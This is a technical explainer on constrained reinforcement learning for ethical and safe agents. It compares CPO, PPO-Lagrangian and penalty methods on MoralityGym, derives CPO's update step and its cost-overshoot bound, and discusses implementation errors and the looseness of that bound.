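Rosen and colleagues tested five kinds of agent, with three training runs for each learning method. One agent acted at random. Another used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and learned from the task reward alone. "PPO Shaped" subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 50. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, had a cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual method and raises the multiplier on cost while the cost exceeds the limit.

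Rosen and colleagues used four chains. The utility chain minimises harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. The dual-process chain adds bans on personally harming each group, each ranked just above the norm on total harm to that group. The other two chains add the agent's own safety, ranked just above harm to other robots. Each number in the table is the unweighted average of the morality metric over the scenarios tested with that chain.

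| Chain | PPO Shaped | CPO | Random | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Utility, with agent's safety | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Dual-process | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Dual-process, with agent's safety | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

PPO Shaped had the highest score in all 14 combinations of chain and scenario. CPO came second in 12. The random agent beat CPO in the other two, both of which gave the agent a chance to sacrifice itself. The random agent also beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 of the 14.

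This result is weaker evidence for a fixed penalty over a limit than it first appears, because Rosen and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and in a trolley problem someone usually gets hurt whatever the agent does. In the scenario above, the lowest possible cost is 0.6, so no policy can meet the limit. CPO would then spend many of its updates on recovery steps, which ignore reward and only lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.001, so cost had little effect until the multiplier grew. This could explain much of the difference between the two methods, though Rosen and colleagues did not test it.

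The metric also leaves out the task reward, so an agent that only minimizes cost can get a perfect score without ever reaching its goal. These scores therefore don't show which method earns the most reward within a cost limit.

Lower-ranked norms also have little influence on training. In a scenario with five relevant norms and β = 0.01, the top norm's weight is about 206 million times the bottom norm's. If the cost is scaled between 0 and 1, as the software allows, the worst violation of the bottom norm adds only about five billionths to it. In the lever scenario with "never push" first, PPO Shaped would gain about 0.1 of reward from saving two lives, no more than it loses by taking one extra step. Rosen and colleagues found that CPO and PPO Shaped followed the highest-ranked norms well, often at the expense of the lower ones.

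### What a single total cannot express

Large weights can rank three fixed choices correctly, but a limit on total cost doesn't preserve the ranking. Suppose "never push" comes first and the limit is 1. The agent may then do nothing in every episode, which kills five people but breaks no higher norm. It may also pull the lever in 499 episodes out of 500 and push the bystander in the other one, because the expected cost is again about 1. Someone who ranks "never push" first would reject the second policy, but both policies satisfy the limit, so the choice between them depends on the task reward.

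Separate limits can restore the ranking. The designer first finds the lowest achievable rate of pushing, which is zero, and makes it a limit. Among the policies that meet that limit, the lowest achievable number of deaths is three, so this becomes the second limit. Training then maximises the reward within both limits. The agent always pulls the lever, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight of 200. However, this method requires an extra round of training for every norm, and the limits are so tight that any estimation error could lead the agent to violate them. Rosen and colleagues note that methods that enforce strict priorities like this have had comparatively little benchmarking.

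Separate limits can also handle norms of equal importance, which morality chains cannot do because they require every norm to have its own rank. Rosen and colleagues list this among the limitations. If two equally important norms conflict, there may be no policy that meets both limits, and the designer still has to decide which one to relax.

A limit above zero cannot express an absolute prohibition, because it allows a forbidden act if the act is rare enough. Setting d = 0, which Glazier and colleagues describe as a hard constraint, enforces the prohibition only if costs are never negative.

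But a limit of zero can rule out too much. In Glazier and colleagues' grid worlds, one action in ten fails and the agent makes a random move instead. An agent walking beside a forbidden square will sometimes move into it by accident, so a limit of zero also bans the path next to the square. If every route to the goal passes such a square, the agent cannot reach the goal within the limit. Language models have a similar problem. They usually give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so their expected cost can get very close to zero but never reach it.

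Even where some violations are unavoidable, many people would object to treating them as a quantity to minimize. Suppose the delivery robot could push one person into the river now to avoid a situation in which it would probably push two people later. Minimizing the expected total cost would require pushing the one person now. Someone who thinks pushing people is simply wrong would say that the robot shouldn't do so even to prevent its own future violations.

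### Logical formulas instead of costs

Some norms depend on the order of events. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home-care robot that should usually serve breakfast after the shower and give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. They argue that rewards for such requirements are hard to design, and use *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, instead. The designer writes the norm as a formula, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first".

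Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time. In each state from which success is still possible, it picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the chance of success at or above the threshold. They prove that the algorithm ends at a policy that satisfies the formula and can't be improved by any single permitted change. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require several changes at once.

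They tested the method on two problems. It found the best policy on the one with four states but got stuck at a worse policy on the one with six, so they added random exploration. For the hazard formula, even with the best amount of exploration, the method found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. It considers only deterministic policies, which could also reduce the reward it achieves, and it doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms.

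A numerical constraint in a CMDP can express a formula like the one about the hazard, although Makarova and Abbas contrast their logical constraint with such constraints. The state must record whether the robot has entered a hazard, and an episode must end with a cost of 1 if the robot entered a hazard before reaching the goal or never reached the goal. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of failure, so a limit of 0.15 expresses the same requirement. The home-care rules would work in the same way if the state recorded what the robot had already done that day and whether it was a fasting day.

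Makarova and Abbas's algorithm checks the threshold in each state from which success is possible, whereas a limit on expected cost lets safe situations offset risky ones. An outsider can also check a formula more easily than a list of weights, because the formula is an explicit statement of what the robot must do.

### Reasons instead of costs

Dargasz objects to numerical values for a different reason. Suppose someone is drowning and another person is blocking the bridge. A robot trained on numerical values will push past or wait depending on which total is higher, even though nobody may have considered this moral conflict when setting the values. She also argues that using rewards commits the designer to *consequentialism*, the view that only an action's outcomes determine whether it is right.

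The second objection applies only partly to costs. The norm against pushing in MoralityGym concerns how a death comes about, so an agent can incur a high cost for the action that leads to the fewest deaths. But a cost doesn't reflect why an agent acted. A robot that stays off the bridge because the surface is slippery incurs the same cost as one that stays off to protect the people on it, and the first robot may start pushing people when the bridge dries.

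Dargasz instead gives the robot reasons in the form of default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them. If the robot can't satisfy both, a priority order determines which one it follows. Separate components then make sure that the robot meets the resulting obligation. For example, a *shield* can block moves that would push someone, while a trained network carries out rescues. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the missing rule.

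This makes the robot more predictable and its decisions easier to explain, because the same morally relevant facts always lead to the same obligation. But a fixed priority ignores probabilities. If "do not push" outranks "rescue", the robot will wait for the bridge to clear even if the probability of knocking someone off is only 0.0001 and the person in the water will certainly drown. A robot that minimizes expected cost would weigh 0.0001 against 1 and cross. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for her framework.

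She built a prototype, tested it in simulated versions of the bridge, and describes the first results as promising. A rule-based program acted as the moral judge, so the experiments show that the robot can learn priorities a programmer has already written down, but not that real stakeholders would give consistent feedback.

A robot could also use reasons and cost limits together. Its reasons could determine which norms apply in a given situation, and a cost limit could replace the shield when every available move carries some risk.

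## How does Constrained Policy Optimization compute an update?

CPO starts each update with a policy π_k and data gathered by running it. It then looks for a nearby policy that earns more reward and has an expected cost at or below the limit d. CPO has to check the new policy against this limit using only data from π_k. Running every candidate to measure its cost would be slow, and in the real world it could cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

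*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's results from an old policy's data. The standard method weights each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it, which means multiplying the probability ratios for all its actions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to choose each of the 100 actions in a trajectory, the trajectory's weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, and a few such trajectories dominate the estimate. Achiam and colleagues avoid this by replacing expected cost with a *surrogate*, an approximation they can estimate from the old policy's data.

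### Predicting the cost of a new policy

An exact formula links the expected costs of the two policies:

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage of action a in state s under π_k. E averages over the states and actions of the new policy π, with less weight on later steps. Dividing by 1 − γ turns this per-step average into a discounted total.

The surrogate has the same form, but it averages over states visited by π_k and actions chosen by the new policy π. To estimate it, CPO multiplies each recorded action's cost advantage by π(a|s)/π_k(a|s), so each weight contains one ratio instead of a hundred.

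Suppose an assistant answers a first prompt in detail with probability 0.2, and the user asks a risky follow-up if and only if the answer is detailed. The assistant answers the follow-up harmfully with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A new policy raises the two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.15, which raises the expected cost to 0.045. The surrogate estimates the new cost by adding two terms to the old cost of 0.02: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the extra detailed answers and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the higher chance of a harmful answer. The resulting estimate of 0.04 is 0.005 too low because the second term uses the old probability of a follow-up, 0.2, instead of the new one, 0.3.

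The missing 0.005 is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.05. Halving both changes would cut the error to a quarter, so the surrogate quickly becomes more accurate as the policies get closer. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such surrogates as first-order approximations, though they are not necessarily linear.

CPO therefore keeps each change small. At every update, it tries to solve this problem, with states from π_k and actions from π:

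maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to:

- J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence of π from π_k ≤ δ

The policies that meet the second condition form the *trust region*, and δ is the step size. Achiam and colleagues also derived a version that adds a margin for the surrogate's error and would, in theory, keep every policy within the limit. They chose the trust region because the margin is so large when γ is close to 1 that the policy would barely change. With the trust region, an update can exceed the limit, but only by a bounded amount.

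### From data to a linear problem

Solving even this problem exactly is impractical when the policy is a neural network. CPO solves a simpler version, which it builds from four estimates:

- g, the reward gradient, is the rate at which the reward surrogate rises as each weight in the network increases.
- b, the cost gradient, is the same thing for the cost surrogate.
- c = J_C(π_k) − d is the gap between the current expected cost and the limit. It is negative when the policy is under the limit.
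- H is the curvature of the average KL divergence, a square matrix with one row and one column for each weight.

For the Ant-Circle robot, Achiam and colleagues used batches of 100,000 steps, enough for 200 trajectories of 500 steps. They set γ to 0.995 and δ to 0.01. To estimate advantages, CPO trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. Milosevic and colleagues point out that TRPO doesn't need the second network because it has no cost limit.

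An estimate of the cost advantage can rely mainly on the costs recorded later in the trajectory or mainly on the value network's predictions. With the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that relying entirely on recorded costs led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, which caused CPO to take unsafe steps. This is plausibly because, when a policy is over the limit, overestimating the cost gradient b makes a small change seem enough to bring the policy back under it.

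If x is the change in the weights, the simpler problem is:

maximise gᵀx

subject to:

- c + bᵀx ≤ 0
- ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here gᵀx and bᵀx are linear predictions of the gain in reward and the change in cost. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at the current policy, so a linear approximation of it would be zero everywhere. CPO therefore uses the next term, which is quadratic.

The update needs the matrix H because equal changes in a weight can have very different effects on behavior. Suppose a single weight θ is the log-odds of a risky answer. Adding 0.2 to θ gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 if the answer's probability starts at 50%, but only about 0.0002 if it starts at 1%. Huo, Dash and colleagues explain in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) that ordinary gradient descent ignores such differences, which makes it very sensitive to step size.

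### Solving for two multipliers

The linear problem has one unknown for each weight in the network. With a single cost limit, its dual has only two unknowns, the multipliers λ and ν. In CPO's notation, ν is the price of cost, and λ is the price of moving away from the current policy. For any given λ and ν, the best change in the weights is

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

The multiplier ν therefore turns the step away from directions that raise cost, and λ sets its length. Achiam and colleagues give a formula for each multiplier, so CPO doesn't need to search for them. The formulas use three numbers:

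- q = gᵀH⁻¹g
- r = gᵀH⁻¹b
- s = bᵀH⁻¹b

A positive r means the best step for reward also raises cost. The largest predicted change in cost within the trust region is √(2δs), so a larger s lets CPO change cost more in one update.

If the best step for reward already meets the limit, ν is zero and CPO proposes that step. Otherwise, provided that some step in the trust region does meet the limit, the update follows the boundary of the cost constraint, as *CSPO* (2026) puts it. The step must then satisfy bᵀx = −c and ½ xᵀHx = δ. Substituting the expression for x into these two equations gives

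λ = √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s))

ν = (r + λc) / s

### An example with two weights

Suppose the network has only two weights and H is the identity matrix, so ½ xᵀHx is half the squared length of the step. Let g = (3, 4), b = (0, 1), c = −0.1 and δ = 0.02. The first weight affects only reward, while the second affects both reward and cost. The policy is 0.1 under its limit, and the trust region is a circle with a radius of 0.2.

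Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.12, 0.16), with a predicted reward gain of 1. But this step would raise cost by 0.16, which is 0.06 more than the limit allows. The designer could shorten the step to (0.075, 0.1), but this would reduce the predicted reward gain to 0.625.

CPO changes the direction of the step instead. With q = 25, r = 4 and s = 1, the formulas give λ = √(9/0.03) ≈ 17.3 and ν ≈ 4 − 1.73 = 2.27. The step is then ((3, 4) − 2.27 × (0, 1)) / 17.3 ≈ (0.173, 0.1). It raises cost by the full 0.1 available, and the rest of the movement is in the first weight, which doesn't affect cost. The predicted reward gain is 0.92, about 92% of the gain without the cost limit.

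For small changes, each multiplier is the rate at which the predicted reward gain increases as its constraint is loosened. Raising the cost limit by 0.01 would add about 0.02 to that gain, and so would raising δ by 0.001.

The table keeps both gradients fixed and changes only the gap.

| Gap c | Step | ν | Predicted reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.17 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 1.00 |
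| −0.10 | (0.173, 0.10) | 2.27 | 0.92 |
| 0 | (0.20, 0) | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | (0.173, −0.10) | 5.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | no step meets the limit | – | – |

At a gap of −0.30, no step in the trust region could raise the cost to the limit, so CPO can leave the constraint out of the update. At 0.10, the policy is over the limit, but a step can still bring the cost back to the limit and gain a little reward. At 0.30, even the largest possible cut of 0.2 is too small, so CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers cost.

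### A missing factor of ½

In the appendix that derives the formulas for the multipliers, the trust region is xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the ½ in the main text. Using the appendix's formulas with δ = 0.02 in the example gives λ = 30, ν = 1 and a step of (0.1, 0.1). The predicted reward gain falls to 0.7, and the step uses only half of the permitted KL divergence. The dual problem in the main text contains the same error.

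The mistake shortens steps, which makes CPO more cautious, but it can also make CPO stop optimizing reward too early. When the policy is over its limit, the appendix treats the limit as unreachable if c²/s is above δ, although the correct threshold is 2δ. Replacing δ with 2δ throughout the appendix fixes both problems. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, makes this change in its version of CPO.

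The appendix also minimises where the main text maximises, which reverses the sign of r. OmniSafe appears to mix the two conventions, computing r as in the main text and ν as in the appendix. As a result, a policy under its limit gets ν = 0 whenever r is positive, which is when CPO may need to turn the step away from cost. The library also seems to measure c over a whole episode but b per step, without dividing by 1 − γ, which makes the policy seem further from its limit than it is. If so, a disappointing result from this code could be due to the implementation rather than the algorithm.

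### Finding the step without the matrix

The formulas require H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, but H is large even for a small network. The Ant-Circle policy has about 4,500 weights, so its H has about 20 million entries. Like TRPO, CPO therefore uses the *conjugate gradient* method, which avoids writing out H.

The method finds H⁻¹g by solving Hv = g for the vector v. It starts with a guess for v, checks how far Hv is from g, and improves the guess one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each iteration needs the product of H and a single vector, which software can compute from derivatives of the KL divergence. In exact arithmetic, the method may need as many iterations as there are weights, but *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) reports that ten iterations worked well and more did not speed up learning.

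CPO runs the method once for g and once for b. It then computes q, r and s from simple products of the resulting vectors, and uses the formulas to find the multipliers and the proposed step.

### Checking the step on recorded data

The proposed step relies on approximations that may be inaccurate far from the current weights, so CPO tests the step before accepting it. Using the recorded states and actions, CPO computes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence with the new weights. If either is too high, it shortens the step and tries again, a procedure called a *backtracking line search*. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that, without the line search, its algorithm occasionally takes large steps that cause a catastrophic loss of performance.

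The approximations are poor when harmful answers are rare. Suppose an assistant gives a risky answer to a single prompt 1% of the time, and a single weight is the log-odds of that answer. The risky answer earns more reward, the limit on its rate is 4%, and δ is 0.02. Under the linear approximation, the largest permitted step would raise the rate to 3%, so CPO proposes the full step. The table shows what happens if CPO multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failure.

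| Fraction of the step | Actual rate of risky answers | KL divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0% | 0.078 | reject |
| 80% | 4.8% | 0.038 | reject |
| 64% | 3.5% | just under 0.02 | accept |

OmniSafe uses the same factor of 0.8, makes up to 20 attempts, and leaves the policy unchanged if they all fail. If the policy starts under the limit, OmniSafe also rejects steps that lower the reward surrogate. If the policy starts over the limit, OmniSafe checks only that the surrogate cost does not rise, so an accepted step may still leave the policy over the limit.

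The line search can correct errors in the linear forecast but not in the surrogate. In the two-prompt example, it would still miss the extra cost of 0.005 because the recorded data contain too few risky follow-ups. It also cannot detect errors in the estimated advantages.

### New multipliers at every update

CPO discards both multipliers after each update and calculates new ones from the next batch. In the example, if the gap changes from −0.1 to 0.1 between two updates, ν rises from 2.27 to 5.73 at once. A primal-dual method would instead adjust its old multiplier by an amount that depends on a learning rate the designer has to choose. Achiam and colleagues say that CPO's fresh multipliers "exactly enforce constraints", but this is true only of the linear problem.

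The disadvantage is that ν depends on a single batch. If the true gap is −0.1 but a noisy sample gives an estimate of 0, CPO uses a multiplier of 4 instead of 2.27 and loses about a third of the available reward gain. If the true gap is 0 but the estimate is −0.1, CPO proposes a step that raises cost by 0.1 when cost is already at the limit. *CAPSULE* (2026) lists sampling noise and approximation bias among CPO's weaknesses.

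### The cost of an update on a large network

The table gives the work for one update with a single cost limit and ten conjugate gradient iterations for each gradient.

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Sample trajectories | Run the policy for a whole batch |
| Estimate g and b | Compute two gradients and train two value networks |
| Find H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b | Multiply H by about 20 vectors, each time at roughly the cost of a gradient |
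| Solve for λ and ν | Do arithmetic on a few numbers |
| Line search | Run the network over the recorded data once per attempt |

The products with H would take most of the computation if CPO used the whole batch for them. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* recommends using only 10% of the data, since approximating H harms the step only slightly. Twenty products then take about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. *CAPSULE* still criticises CPO for substantial computational overhead. Both assessments are reasonable, because the extra work is modest compared with one gradient over a large batch, but CPO repeats it at every update.

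Memory is a larger concern for language models. With seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, call such matrices intractable and say that even K-FAC, a compact approximation, would need too much memory. CPO can avoid this problem because the conjugate gradient method never stores H. According to Huo and colleagues, the method uses about as much memory as a single forward and backward pass through the network, though it needs several additional passes.

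CPO still has to store several vectors as long as the list of weights, namely g, b and the two solutions, plus some working space. For a seven-billion-weight model, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. That is a lot of memory, but a cluster that can already train the model can provide it.

Melo and colleagues reduced the computation by modelling curvature only in the network's last layer. They used this curvature estimate to drop the tokens most likely to make an update unstable (fewer than 8% of the total) and trained on the rest. Their method shows that computing some curvature information is practical for a language model, but it has no cost limit, so it doesn't show that CPO's whole update is practical.

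## How far can one update exceed the cost limit?

Achiam and colleagues prove that after one CPO update the expected cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where π_{k+1} is the updated policy. Everything after d is the *step-size term*, the most by which the update can overshoot the limit. It depends on the step size δ, the discount factor γ and ε_C, the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. In the CPO experiments, the step-size term was about 5,629 times ε_C, while the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The theorem is correct, but at those settings it rules out very little.

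### Deriving the bound

The solution to CPO's update problem has a surrogate cost at or below d, so its true cost can exceed d by no more than the surrogate underestimates it. The proof therefore needs an upper bound on the surrogate's error.

It starts from the earlier exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies:

J_C(π_{k+1}) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the new policy's states and actions. An action's cost advantage is its immediate cost, plus γ times the old policy's expected cost from the next state, minus the old policy's expected cost from the current state. If we sum the discounted advantages along a trajectory of the new policy, the old policy's expected cost from each later state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the trajectory's total cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the same starting state.

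The next move replaces the new policy's states with the old policy's. Let Ā(s) be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state s, and let ρ_k(s) and ρ_{k+1}(s) be the shares of discounted time that the old and new policies spend there. The exact formula weights Ā(s) by ρ_{k+1}(s), but the surrogate weights it by ρ_k(s). The surrogate's error is therefore

Σ_s (ρ_{k+1}(s) − ρ_k(s)) × Ā(s) / (1 − γ)

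No Ā(s) is further from zero than ε_C, so the error is at most

ε_C × Σ_s |ρ_{k+1}(s) − ρ_k(s)| / (1 − γ)

This is a case of Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the sum of products.

The proof then needs to bound the change in states by the change in actions. It measures the change in actions by the *total variation distance* TV(s), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities in state s. If the new policy raises the chance of a harmful answer from 5% to 10%, for instance, TV(s) is 0.05. The lemma is

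Σ_s |ρ_{k+1}(s) − ρ_k(s)| ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) × E[TV(s)]

with the average taken over the old policy's states. To see where the factors come from, imagine running both policies side by side and making them choose the same action as often as possible. In state s they choose differently with probability TV(s), and in the worst case they never visit the same state again. One different choice can then affect every later step, and those steps have a total discounted weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is there because the sum counts probability once in the state it leaves and once in the state where it arrives.

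Achiam published this lemma in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), a year before CPO. The lemma uses the average change across states, while the bound in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses the largest change in any state, which can't be measured when there are too many states to visit. That paper's algorithm limits the average change anyway, as a heuristic, and the lemma provides a justification for doing so.

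CPO caps the average KL divergence at δ, so the proof has to bound total variation in terms of KL divergence. *Pinsker's inequality* gives TV(s) ≤ √(KL(s)/2) in every state. *Jensen's inequality* implies that the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Together they give E[TV(s)] ≤ √(E[KL(s)]/2) ≤ √(δ/2).

Multiplying the three factors gives ε_C/(1 − γ) × 2γ/(1 − γ) × √(δ/2), which equals the step-size term because 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ). Adding this term to the surrogate cost, which is at most d, completes the proof.

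If the old policy met the cost limit, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that one update can lower the expected reward by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the reward equivalent of ε_C.

### What each factor does

The step-size term grows with the square root of δ. If ε_C stays the same, dividing δ by 4 halves the term, and dividing δ by 100 cuts it to a tenth.

The γ in the numerator is usually close to 1, so it makes little difference in practice. It appears because the policy cannot influence the first state. At γ = 0, only the first step counts, so the surrogate is exact and the term is zero.

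The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once to convert an average per step into a discounted total, and again because the lemma assumes that a single different choice can change every later state. Because the factor is squared, keeping the term constant as γ approaches 1 requires δ to shrink in proportion to the fourth power of 1 − γ. For example, halving 1 − γ from 0.01 to 0.005 requires reducing δ to about a sixteenth of its value.

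ε_C measures how much the expected cost would change if the agent took one action from the new policy and then went back to the old one, in the state where this matters most. In the earlier drug-dose example, raising the chance of a harmful answer from 5% to 10% gave an expected cost advantage of 0.05, so ε_C would be at least 0.05. A large improvement in one state also raises ε_C. Suppose the new policy stops giving harmful answers to a prompt where half the old answers were harmful. The surrogate counts this saving at the old frequency of the prompt, so it will underestimate the total cost if the prompt becomes less common.

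### The size of the step-size term

The table compares a γ of 0.995, which Achiam and colleagues used in all their experiments, with two lower values. The second and third columns use their δ of 0.01, and the fourth uses a maximum cost of 1 per step.

| γ | Step-size term | Term if ε_C = 0.1 | Highest possible total cost | δ that keeps the term at 1 if ε_C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 × ε_C | 1.3 | 10 | 0.006 |
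| 0.99 | 1,400 × ε_C | 140 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.995 | 5,629 × ε_C | 563 | 200 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

With ε_C = 0.1, the bound is informative at γ = 0.9 but not at the two higher values of γ, where the step-size term is larger than the highest cost any policy could incur. At γ = 0.995 and a limit of 10, the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.034.

The clearest case is Point-Gather, an experiment in which a simple simulated robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. Each bomb it collects has a cost of 1 and there are eight bombs, so an episode can never cost more than 8. The limit is 0.1. The bound is informative only if it is below 8, which requires ε_C to be below about 0.0014. An update that made the robot one percentage point more likely to hit a bomb in some state could easily exceed this value. The bound also assumes that trajectories never end, although an episode lasts only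 15 steps.

A designer could try to fix this by reducing the step size δ, but training would become extremely slow. With δ = 0.01, one update can move a 50% probability to about 57%. With δ = 3 × 10⁻⁸, one update can move it to only 50.01%, so reaching 57% would take more than 500 updates, each of which needs a new batch of data.

Lowering γ is easier but changes what the limit covers. At γ = 0.9, a cost 50 steps ahead is weighted at about 0.5%. Ant-Circle episodes last 500 steps, so the bound would apply almost entirely to the first tenth of each episode. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) makes a related point about reward, that trust-region methods perform best when γ is close to 1, where the bounds fail to justify them.

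The size of the term also makes it hard to see what the cost constraint contributes. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the matching bound for an update that has a trust region but no cost constraint:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + [(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γ] × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Without the constraint, the increase is at most 5,829 times ε_C at γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. If the old policy is exactly at the limit, adding the constraint lowers this worst case by only about 3%. That figure understates the constraint's value, because the constraint removes the part of the cost increase that the surrogate can predict. Most of the bound comes from the surrogate's maximum possible error, and the actual error is usually far smaller.

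### Where the proof loses accuracy

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, but only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. When the policies differ, the gap between the two sides can be large.

The earlier example with two prompts shows where the gap comes from. The new policy raises the chance of a detailed first answer from 0.2 to 0.3 and the chance of a harmful reply to the follow-up from 0.1 to 0.15. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost rises from 0.018 to 0.0405, while the surrogate predicts 0.036. Suppose d is also 0.036 and δ equals the average KL divergence between the policies, about 0.003, so the new policy just meets both of CPO's conditions. The theory applies to infinite trajectories, so assume each finished conversation stays in a final state with no further cost.

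| Stage of the proof | Largest possible overshoot |
|---|---|
| Exact error of the surrogate | 0.0045 |
| Replace every cost advantage with ε_C = 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Bound the change in states by the change in actions | 0.098 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality | 0.12 |
| Apply Jensen's inequality | 0.35 |

The final bound is about 78 times the true overshoot. The lemma about states loosens it the most, because it allows for conversations that never rejoin after a different first answer, whereas these all end after the second prompt at the latest. Jensen's inequality loosens the bound by another factor of about three. The inequality is most accurate when the policy changes equally in every state, but here the final state accounts for 88% of the discounted time and the policy doesn't change there.

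### Faster than the square root

Suppose the new policy makes only half of each change, so the two probabilities rise to 0.25 and 0.125. The average KL divergence falls to about a quarter, from 0.003 to 0.0008. This alone would cut the step-size term by about half, and ε_C also halves, from 0.05 to 0.025, so the term falls to about a quarter, from 0.35 to 0.09. The surrogate's true error also falls to about a quarter.

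This holds more generally if the policy changes only a little in every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves that if the total variation distance is at most α in every state, the surrogate's error is at most 4γAα²/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest advantage of any action in any state. The theorem is about reward, but the proof also works for cost. Since α² is at most the largest KL divergence in any state, capping that divergence at δ makes the bound proportional to δ. Halving the bound would then require halving δ instead of cutting it to a quarter. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, however, the bound is still about 1,592 times A.

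CPO caps only the average KL divergence, so a policy can change drastically in a rare state. Suppose a topic takes up 0.1% of an assistant's discounted time and the policy changes only there. A cap of 0.01 on the average then allows a divergence of 10 on that topic, enough to raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.005% to 100%. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1, ε_C is then about 1. A cap a quarter as large would still allow a rise from 9% to 100%, so ε_C could still be 0.91. The surrogate includes these harmful answers, but weights them by how often the topic came up under the old policy.

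A cap in every state would prevent this, but *Trust Region Policy Optimization* rejects it as impractical because it would require a separate constraint for each state.

### Nobody knows ε_C in advance

Calculating the step-size term before an update requires ε_C, which depends on the new policy. ε_C is also a maximum over all states, including states the old policy never visited. After CPO has proposed a policy, a designer can use the recorded data to estimate Ā(s) for the recorded states. The largest estimate is only a rough guide to ε_C, because a dangerous state may be missing from the data.

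The algorithm in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* removes the new policy from the formula by replacing ε with the largest advantage of any single action in any state. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, this is at most 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.995, this bound is 200, which makes the step-size term about 1.1 million, although the total cost can never exceed 200. Achiam acknowledges that a worst-case value may make the steps too cautious, while a heuristic value may let performance get worse.

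Subtracting the step-size term from the limit would keep even the worst overshoot within d, but it can make the limit impossible to meet. If d is 10 and the term is 563, the adjusted limit is −553, which no policy can meet when costs are zero or more. Achiam and colleagues instead create a margin by raising the cost. In most of their experiments, they add to each step's cost the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. This makes CPO more cautious near danger, but the proof doesn't determine how large the addition should be.

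### Environments that forget mistakes

The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unnecessarily large when the effects of an action soon fade. If a robot takes a wrong turn but is back on its usual route ten steps later, the wrong turn doesn't affect which states it visits after that.

Dai and Gluzman replace this factor with an *ergodicity coefficient*, which measures how long a disturbance to the distribution of states lasts under the new policy. They prove that no smaller number would work in a bound of this form. In a two-state environment where every step halves the disturbance, the coefficient is about 2 instead of 200 at γ = 0.995. The lemma is about states, so the same replacement works for cost, and the step-size term falls from 5,629 ε_C to 56 ε_C.

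This improvement keeps the bound finite when costs are averaged over an endless run instead of discounted. For that setting, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) uses *Kemeny's constant*, the average number of steps needed to reach a state drawn at random from those the policy visits in the long run. The constant is small when the agent can get anywhere quickly, and the larger it is, the more a small change in the policy can affect where the agent spends its time. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses a related measure to extend the method to limits on long-run average cost.

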